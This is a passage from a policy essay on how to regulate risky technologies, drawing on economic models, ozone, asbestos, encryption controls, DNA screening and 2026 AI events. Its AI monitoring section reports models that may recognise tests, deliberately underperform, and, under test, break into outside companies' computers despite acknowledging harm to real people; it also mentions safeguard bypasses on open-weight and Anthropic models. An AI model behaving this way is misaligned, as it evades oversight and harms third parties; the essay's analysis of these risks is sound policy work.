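Waiting also helps only if people learn something from it. If they know no more at the end of the first period than at the start, releasing the technology then is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. They would do better never to release it, and by waiting they would have given up the 8 they could have expected from releasing it at the start.

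Some dangers appear only when a technology is used, so finding them requires a trial rather than waiting. A trial at one tenth of full scale puts 10 at risk instead of 100. In this example, a trial at a fraction *s* of full scale is worth 9 − *s*, so a smaller trial is better, provided that it still shows whether the danger is real.

Real trials can miss the danger. If this one detects it only half the time, and people release the technology whenever the trial finds nothing wrong, the plan is worth 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 100) = 4.4, much less than releasing the technology at once. The trial has to catch the danger at least nine times in ten to be the better choice. Even a small trial can also cause the full harm. If showing the pandemic recipe to a tenth of its potential readers were enough to cause the whole loss of 100, the trial would be worth −0.1.

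Being able to stop a danger halfway raises the value of immediate release from 8 to 13, well above the value of waiting. Any response that keeps the loss below 90 makes immediate release better than waiting. This is a strong argument for review and response, because the response doesn't have to be very good as long as it arrives before most of the damage is done.

These sums assume that a loss of 100 is ten times as bad as a loss of 10 and that the 10% is known. Both assumptions are doubtful for a catastrophe. The example is more useful for showing which facts matter than for deciding a real case.

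Fisher later wrote that option value arises when people are uncertain about future costs and benefits, can expect to learn more, and face at least one choice they cannot reverse. Often all the choices are irreversible. Judge Richard Posner argued that modest cuts in greenhouse gases now would preserve the option to slow global warming more cheaply later, since the gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time. But a company that builds a cleaner power station cannot get its money back if warming turns out to be mild, and some economists have concluded that uncertainty is a reason to invest less. Fisher thought the theory alone could not settle whether to act sooner or later on climate.

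Sunstein thinks the likely losses from warming are large enough to justify the investment. That seems right, but this justification depends on the size of the losses, not on option value.

### How fast a technology should spread

Governments can also slow a technology's spread. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) works out how slowly a technology should spread if every industry could use it and it might do great harm.

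In their model the new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may bring a "disaster", such as mass unemployment or a wave of AI-aided cyberattacks. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. If one happens, some industries will be unable to go back to the old technology. In simplified form, an industry should adopt the new technology when

yearly gain > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × cost of being stuck

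Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In the paper's numerical example, people initially see a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The industries where a disaster would do least damage therefore adopt the new technology first, and the rest follow at an increasing pace. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

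Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does proportionately more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth increases the potential damage. Faster growth also moves more of the benefit into the distant future, so a few years' delay matters less. When the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, they find instead that faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

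Those decades depend on the example's assumptions and are not a forecast. The two technologies start out equally good, so early adopters gain almost nothing at first. The harm from a disaster is also one to five times as large as everything the affected industries produce with the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the real values.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how few industries use the technology. If people learn mainly through use, as doctors did with Epic's sepsis tool, slow adoption slows learning. They accept that this might justify experiments in a few industries, and that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

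Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the harm. More dangerous industries might also adopt it before safer ones. A social media company, for instance, could profit from disinformation that does great damage to democracy. A uniform tax would slow adoption in every industry but leave the order unchanged. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a disaster looks unlikely enough, while letting the others decide for themselves whether to use it.

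In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people learn about a technology both by doing, which means scaling it up and risking irreversible harm, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. In the model, a regulator oversees one company that is keener to go ahead than society should be, because it escapes some of the harm or gets an outsized share of the gains. The company may also know things the regulator does not.

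Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a form of adaptive regulation called an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only the evidence it has, and resets the cap as new evidence comes in.

The paper's first theorem is that no other rule offers a better guarantee. The guarantee is that society does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly, whatever the company knows and however eager it is. The reasoning is that an over-eager company will stay below the limit only if it has learned something worrying or thinks it soon might. If the news is bad enough to make such a company hesitate, society is better off when it does.

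The second theorem is about whether regulators will stick to their rule. A regulator might announce a strict policy and later have good reason to drop it, and a company that expects this can plan around it. Among the rules that offer the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. The proof assumes that the technology has a finite number of possible levels.

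Both theorems depend on other strong assumptions. They assume that the technology is either good or bad, that more of a bad one is always worse, and that the company can never scale back down, which is true of a published recipe but not of a model running on the company's own computers. They also assume that the regulator can measure the scale exactly and enforce the cap perfectly, and that there is only one company, so the regulator need not worry about a rival in another country. A speed limit might therefore suit advanced chips, which officials can count, but not the pandemic recipe.

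Koh and Sanguanmoo add that going slowly gives people time to develop defences. They leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. In June 2026 they wrote that, with hindsight, a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments seemed premature, because people had learned a great deal from more powerful systems without significant harm. The next month, companies began to report that AI systems had broken into other companies' computers during tests.

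### The ozone layer

Ozone depletion is the best-known case of a global harm that people noticed and began to reverse. In 1974, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they survive until they drift into the upper atmosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

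In 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Other researchers had expected a slow, slight decline. A NASA satellite had recorded the low readings too, but its software had flagged them as possible errors, and scientists were still checking them. The British team could recognise the change because their station had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected that CFCs damaged it.

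Governments signed the Montreal Protocol as a precaution in September 1987, before scientists had established what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, which would not have been enough to protect the ozone layer. It also required governments to reassess the rules at least every four years in light of the latest science, and they soon tightened them. In 1990 they agreed to phase CFCs out completely by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought the date forward to 1996.

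Countries have since phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). The World Meteorological Organization (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its ozone shortfall peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. Natural variation explains some of the difference between years.

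The WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, as Republic World's *Surging AQI and Toxic Air Dominate Headlines* (2026) reports. The Antarctic date is 92 years after the first warning. CFCs can stay in the atmosphere for decades or even a century, so a ban takes a long time to have its full effect. It also cannot undo the skin cancers that the extra ultraviolet light causes in the meantime.

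NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the release date for the next full reassessment. That report will also cover what would happen to ozone if someone put reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, the idea behind the cancelled British balloon test.

Regulators had several advantages with CFCs. Scientists could measure the damage and trace it to one family of chemicals, a few companies made most of them, and chemists could develop substitutes. People were also lucky that industry had made these compounds with chlorine rather than bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that if industry had used bromine instead, the world could have faced an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, before scientists were prepared to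 understand it.

### Asbestos

Asbestos went much worse, partly because its cancers take a long time to appear. But some of the damage was visible early. In 1930 British government investigators reported that about a quarter of the asbestos workers they examined had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. New rules required factories to control dust, but the rules covered only some jobs and inspectors rarely enforced them.

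Evidence on cancer came later. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that lung cancer was about ten times as common among long-serving workers at one British asbestos factory as among other men. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining of the lungs. Some of their patients had never worked with asbestos but had lived near the mines as children. Mesothelioma was easier to attribute to asbestos than lung cancer was, because it is very rare in people who have not breathed asbestos, whereas lung cancer is also caused by smoking.

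Mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure to asbestos. Suppose each year's use of a material kills 1,000 people 40 years later. A government that banned the material on the day the first victim died would be too late to save about 40,000 others. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999, but mesothelioma still killed about 2,500 people a year there in the 2010s.

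Acemoglu and Lensman's rule that years without observed harm are good news would have misled people about asbestos. Ten years of use without a case of mesothelioma would have been almost no evidence of safety, because the disease usually takes longer than that to develop. A regulator needs some idea of how long a harm takes to appear before treating its absence as reassuring.

The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but still uncertain, would have spared about 34,000 people. The victims' lungs, unlike the ozone layer, could not recover once exposure had stopped, so only action on incomplete evidence could have helped them.

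### How often early warnings are wrong

The European Environment Agency cited the Dutch estimate in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of 14 case studies on hazards including asbestos, CFCs and mad cow disease. Governments repeatedly acted long after the first credible warning. But the editors were looking for lessons from late action, so they mostly chose warnings that had proved right. The book therefore shows the harm caused by delay, but not how often early warnings are mistaken.

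The agency took up that question in a second volume in 2013. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They accepted the label only if a government had acted against the supposed danger and later evidence showed that it had not needed to. Only four cases qualified: the American swine flu scare of 1976, the artificial sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a fungus that American farmers feared would ruin a second maize harvest. In most of the others, they judged that the risk was real, scientists had not settled whether it was real, or no government had regulated it.

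The figure of 4 in 88 is the share of critics' accusations that Hansen and Tickner accepted, not the share of precautionary measures that are unnecessary. Their list could include only cases that somebody had noticed and complained about, so it may miss cases where a company quietly abandons a safe and useful product because it expects regulators to object. Their criteria also exclude consumer scares that led to no regulation, and don't count unsettled cases as false alarms. Tickner was a long-standing advocate of precaution, and a more sceptical reviewer might have classified some of the cases differently.

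Even so, the critics had every reason to put forward their best examples, and strikingly few held up. The study is decent evidence that many famous "false alarms" were not false alarms, but weak evidence about how often precaution goes wrong.

False alarms can also injure people. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the vaccine gave some of them Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The harm from each kind of mistake matters as much as its frequency. In the worked example, permanently stopping a safe technology loses 20 and releasing a dangerous one loses 100, so five false alarms would do as much harm as one missed danger.

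### Monitoring AI in 2026

Unlike ozone or asbestos, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists this among its limitations. It also warns that a model's abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as developers scale it up. That would be a serious problem for a speed limit, because good behaviour at one scale would be weak evidence of good behaviour at the next. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company also thinks a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

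Anthropic nevertheless judged that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this judgement in October and agreed that the risk was probably low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). But METR's main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe.

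The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in Anthropic's internal version that were missing from the public one led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on what Anthropic had written.

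This is a poor basis for review and response. The models' limited ability is reassuring only until they improve, and the tests might not reveal when the risk has gone up. In the worked example, a trial was better than immediate release only if it caught the danger at least nine times in ten, and nobody knows how often Anthropic's tests would catch a misaligned model.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the danger that AI could speed up AI research too much for people to keep it under control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic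 removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it means outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning and have to rely on METR's word.

Some failures have taken a long time to discover. Anthropic's August report disclosed that a gap in the company's filters against help with chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for 11 months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

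AI systems under test at several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, also broke into outside companies' computers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company first found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed some records, and in August staff found a fourth incident from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

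People also disagreed about the cause. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from this. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints his list of complaints. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models' behaviour had been misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that the systems around them were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The cause matters for the remedy, because engineers can fix a faulty test by isolating it properly, but a model that tends to act recklessly will also do so in other work.

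Anthropic notified the affected organisations. It also strengthened its test environments and temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. In October it gave METR's researchers the same access to information as its employees. In *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Global Security Mag quotes Jacob Krell, a security specialist, who welcomed this but doubted that six people could audit such a company, since large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

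Governments mostly responded after incidents had happened. Britain's AI Security Institute investigated an incident in its own testing of an Anthropic model. It found that the model often acknowledged it might harm real people and continued anyway, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in by its systems was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

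Anthropic could look for past incidents because it had kept records of what its models did. Nobody has such records for the copies of an open-weight model that people run on their own computers, so a similar fault in one of those copies might be discovered only when a victim noticed the damage and traced its cause.

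## Whether access controls last as a technology gets cheaper

Governments have kept nuclear weapons from most countries for half a century partly because bomb material has stayed expensive and difficult to make. But most technologies get cheaper, and a control that covers a handful of large laboratories may be useless once thousands of people can afford the same equipment or download what the laboratories made.

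### Costs that move in opposite directions

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, built her 2025 case against AI nonproliferation on this point. She accepts most of her opponents' premises: that AI may soon make it much easier to attack power grids or build biological weapons, that some people will try, that society isn't ready, and that one success could be catastrophic. But she rejects the conclusion that most people should be denied access to such AI indefinitely, as Hendrycks and his co-authors propose.

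Her reason is that developers spend more and more on training the best AI model, while the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Suppose the first model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million to train, spending on the best model triples every year, and the cost of matching that ability falls by two thirds every year.

| Years after the ability appears | Cost of training the best model | Cost of matching the dangerous ability |
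|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $300 million | $33 million |
| 2 | $900 million | $11 million |
| 3 | $2.7 billion | $3.7 million |
| 4 | $8.1 billion | $1.2 million |

A rule on training runs costing more than $50 million would always cover the best model, but after about eight months developers could train a model with the dangerous ability for less. To cover such models after four years, officials would have to lower the limit to about $1 million and inspect a great many ordinary companies. These figures are illustrative and include only training costs. If anyone who matches the ability publishes the model's weights, everyone else pays only to run it.

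Toner therefore distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A government with a frontier target, such as knowing who is building the most powerful systems, can look for enormous clusters of chips. This can keep working because the leaders will always need more chips than anyone else. A government with a fixed-capability target, such as stopping beginners from getting help to make smallpox in a garage, has to restrict more people every year and succeeds less often.

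She imagines a world in which engineers keep finding ways to build a small nuclear bomb with less uranium and less enrichment. At first inspectors could watch the big stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology has not developed this way, but she thinks AI is. She estimates that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

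### The adaptation buffer

Toner criticises supporters of open-source AI who show that controls would fail but don't say how to deal with the danger that remains. She proposes making full use of the adaptation buffer, the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but most attackers cannot do it yet. Governments could use that time to help power companies improve their security, stockpile masks and develop vaccines that work against many viruses.

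Companies and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a dangerous ability, and Toner supports limited controls for this purpose. Researchers can also start the buffer sooner by forecasting the ability earlier. Toner thought that by early 2025 the warning signs were clear enough to start preparing for AI that helps beginners make known pathogens. When Hong and colleagues tested beginners in a laboratory that summer, they found that AI had no significant effect on the core tasks, so Toner's warning came early, when warnings are most useful.

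Some people argue that defenders need no separate preparation, because they can always use the best AI model against attackers who have an older one. Toner thinks this works in some cases. But even if a model designed a vaccine in an afternoon, a factory would still have to make it and nurses would have to inject it.

She admits that the buffer may be too short. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, or power companies might be unable to overhaul their security in time. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she would not "particularly like our chances". She also does not apply the argument to AI systems that escape human control. People have long experience adapting to criminals with better tools, but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

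### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States had already tried to restrict a technology that anyone could copy. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 they could get quick approval for ordinary software if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. Keys that short let American intelligence agencies keep reading foreign messages.

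A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a longer key adds little computing work for the user but is much harder to guess. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, found one of the 40-bit keys in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers. In January 1997 a student at Berkeley broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

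Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The export rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters published the program's code as a book, took it overseas and scanned it back into a computer.

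Foreign companies also made their own encryption products. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 of them, from 35 countries. American software makers complained about lost sales, and online shops needed strong encryption to protect their customers' card numbers. In January 2000 the government relented and let companies export most encryption products after a single technical review.

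The controls had some effect. For much of the 1990s, a lot of software sold outside the United States had weak encryption, though only the intelligence agencies know what they gained from it. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

Encryption was probably harder to control than AI. Its methods fit in a textbook, so there was no chokepoint, whereas training a leading AI model takes a huge number of advanced chips. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the two cases look much more alike.

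### How far behind open-weight models are

The length of the adaptation buffer for AI depends largely on how soon an open-weight model matches the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with an index that combines scores from many tests. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

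The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. It was only 64 days when Kimi's developer released the weights on 4 November. The 64-day figure is more useful for planning defences because it measures how long this level of ability took to become downloadable. The true interval may be longer, since companies sometimes have a model for a while before they release it.

In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of hacking ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The top open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

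Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, the model matched closed models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from fewer tests. It had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the buffer this lag provides seems to have shrunk.

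The estimated lag of open-weight models also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Perhaps some developers train their models, deliberately or not, on the public questions. If so, estimates that rely on public tests make open-weight models look closer to the leading models than they are.

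Being able to download a model also doesn't mean being able to run it. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi series, takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs a rack of expensive chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That would stop most hobbyists, but not a criminal group that could rent the chips. Hobbyists don't have to wait long for a comparable model they can run, either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the best models from a year or less before.

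### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first AI model that could build a sophisticated cyberattack from start to finish by itself. Instead of selling it to the public, the company gave it to selected companies and other defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. This is a practical example of an adaptation buffer, which the company deliberately lengthened by restricting access.

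*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), states that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. By mid-September, a little over five months after the announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities. Fasano and colleagues got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so it has an interest in this comparison, but AISI's testers also found that safeguards hardly hindered their work with open-weight models.

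Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a summary of a paper on what the head start achieved. The researchers compared 13 large American companies in Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not join. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than they otherwise would have, or roughly 36 more per company each month. The estimated increase was about 40% when the comparison group was 26 large companies from outside China.

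The smaller figure is more believable because those 26 companies are more like the ones in Glasswing. It might be slightly too low, because freelancers who hunt for flaws moved from the 13 companies' software to other companies' software, which may have raised the number of flaws found there. But Anthropic chose who took part, and the researchers counted disclosures rather than repairs.

Publishing a fix for a software flaw can help attackers exploit that flaw. Mozilla publishes changes to its Firefox browser before most users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes for six Firefox releases. The model identified the flaws and built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, on users who did not have the update yet. Finding flaws quickly therefore helps defenders less if they are slow to deliver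 the fixes.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and generally supports them, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month when he made the argument, and he saw little sign of disaster. A wave of serious flaws in popular software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept his view, but he was nervous about it and no longer thought "fine" was the right word. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

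His argument does not account for the five months defenders spent using Mythos Preview to fix flaws before GLM-5.3 was released. That head start may partly explain why the release had mild results, so those results are weak evidence of what a release in April would have done.

### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic launched two stronger models: Mythos 5, for selected users, and Fable 5, a public version that was supposed to refuse hacking tasks. Three days later the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that his letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the order was necessary.

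The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the order to an Amazon researcher who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said recalling models on such grounds would halt new releases across the industry.

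On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. That gave around 100 organisations access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). He lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. The public got Fable 5 back the next day.

The order's legal basis was unusual. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology. The department had also said in earlier guidance that using software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

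The encryption disputes of the 1990s did not settle whether governments may control code as well as objects, although Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, thinks they established that governments may. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the encryption rules violated free speech, but it withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court made a final ruling.

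The order shows how quickly a government can restrict a closed model. One letter was enough because every user depended on Anthropic's computers, but it would have had no effect on copies of an open-weight model. The order also shut out defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws, while developers of open-weight models kept working. For about two weeks, then, it probably used up some of the adaptation buffer. Uren (2026) argued that same month in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was too late to keep these abilities from attackers.

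### Screening DNA orders

A physical chokepoint may last longer. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA, and most laboratories order theirs from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones. If software finds a match, an employee investigates and may ask what the customer plans to do. A university that studies influenza will usually get its order, but an unknown buyer with no laboratory should be refused.

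The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen orders, says its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Screening can also miss dangerous orders. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the DNA.

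The rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA are weak. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, which left out privately funded buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new one. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory checks in a biotechnology law, but they will not be binding unless the European Parliament and national governments agree to the law.

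Synthetic DNA is getting cheaper too. A letter cost several dollars in the early 2000s and now costs less than ten cents, and some laboratories can print short stretches on their own machines. Toner's reasoning therefore applies here as well, though the change is slower because machines and chemicals need a supplier and can't be downloaded. A government could require manufacturers to build screening into the machines while there are still few of them, which would be much harder after they had sold thousands without it.

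### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown, think the comparison with nuclear weapons misleads people about what controls on AI can do (*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, 2025). They point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. They also argue that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

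One argument is that access controls depend on excludability, or how easily someone can be kept from getting a thing. On this view, the nuclear regime is an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Uranium and plutonium meet that condition. Advanced chips come closest for AI, since one Taiwanese company makes most of them with machines from one Dutch supplier. But smugglers have taken many chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

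This argument is convincing for fixed capabilities but less so for the frontier. Toner thinks export controls could never stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but might well limit how many organisations can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Recent events give her some support. Officials tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in 2026, and Z.ai reportedly postponed releases as a result. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that these rules, together with better protection against copying closed models' outputs, could widen China's lag to as much as nine months.

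Horowitz and Kahn would rather learn from bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. These are good models for a bank or hospital that wants to use AI safely, but standards do little to stop someone who intends to kill people and has no interest in meeting them.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University offers a more limited defense of the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and reviewed 43 of them. They cover the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

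She accepts that the two technologies are very different, but finds that many of these works do not depend on the technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe how AI rivals might behave. Others use nuclear history to show that ambitious proposals are conceivable, since powerful governments once discussed giving an international body control of atomic energy. Some look for warnings. Toby Ord, for instance, concludes from Soviet spying on the American bomb project that even extreme secrecy would leave rivals close behind, so developers should not count on having time for safety work later.

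Hatz included only works that draw lessons from the nuclear case, so the figure of 43 does not show how many experts find the analogy useful. Her defence is also compatible with much of what Horowitz and Kahn say, because she counts it as a useful result if studying the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a copy of it would fail for AI.

The more practical disagreement is about the value of delay. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that export controls can give a country time before its competitors catch up. Toner goes further and thinks delaying the spread of a dangerous ability is worthwhile if people use the extra time. She has found that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want something similar, such as holding back open releases for a year or two, but they present it as a permanent policy and critics attack it as one.

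How much a delay is worth depends on how fast defenders work. If they fix the same share *f* of the remaining flaws each month, then

share still unfixed after *m* months = (1 − *f*)^*m*

| Share fixed each month | Unfixed after 3 months | Unfixed after 6 months | Unfixed after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 89% | 78% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 30% | 34% | 12% | 1% |

A three-month delay helps a software company a great deal if it fixes 30% of its flaws a month, but does little for a hospital that fixes 2%, which would benefit more from money for new equipment. This comparison doesn't count flaws that programmers add during the delay, and attackers may need only one of the flaws that remain.

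Defences against a new virus take much longer to build than most software fixes, as the wait for COVID-19 vaccines showed. If AI ever made something like the pandemic recipe available, a head start of six or seven months would be enough only if people had started preparing before the first model could produce it.

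## What past halts achieved and what they cost

A moratorium is another way to gain time. Scientists and governments have tried several on research and civilian technology. Not all of them held, and a few caused harm.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried about putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria related to those in the human gut. In April 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off such an experiment, met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That July they published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone such experiments.

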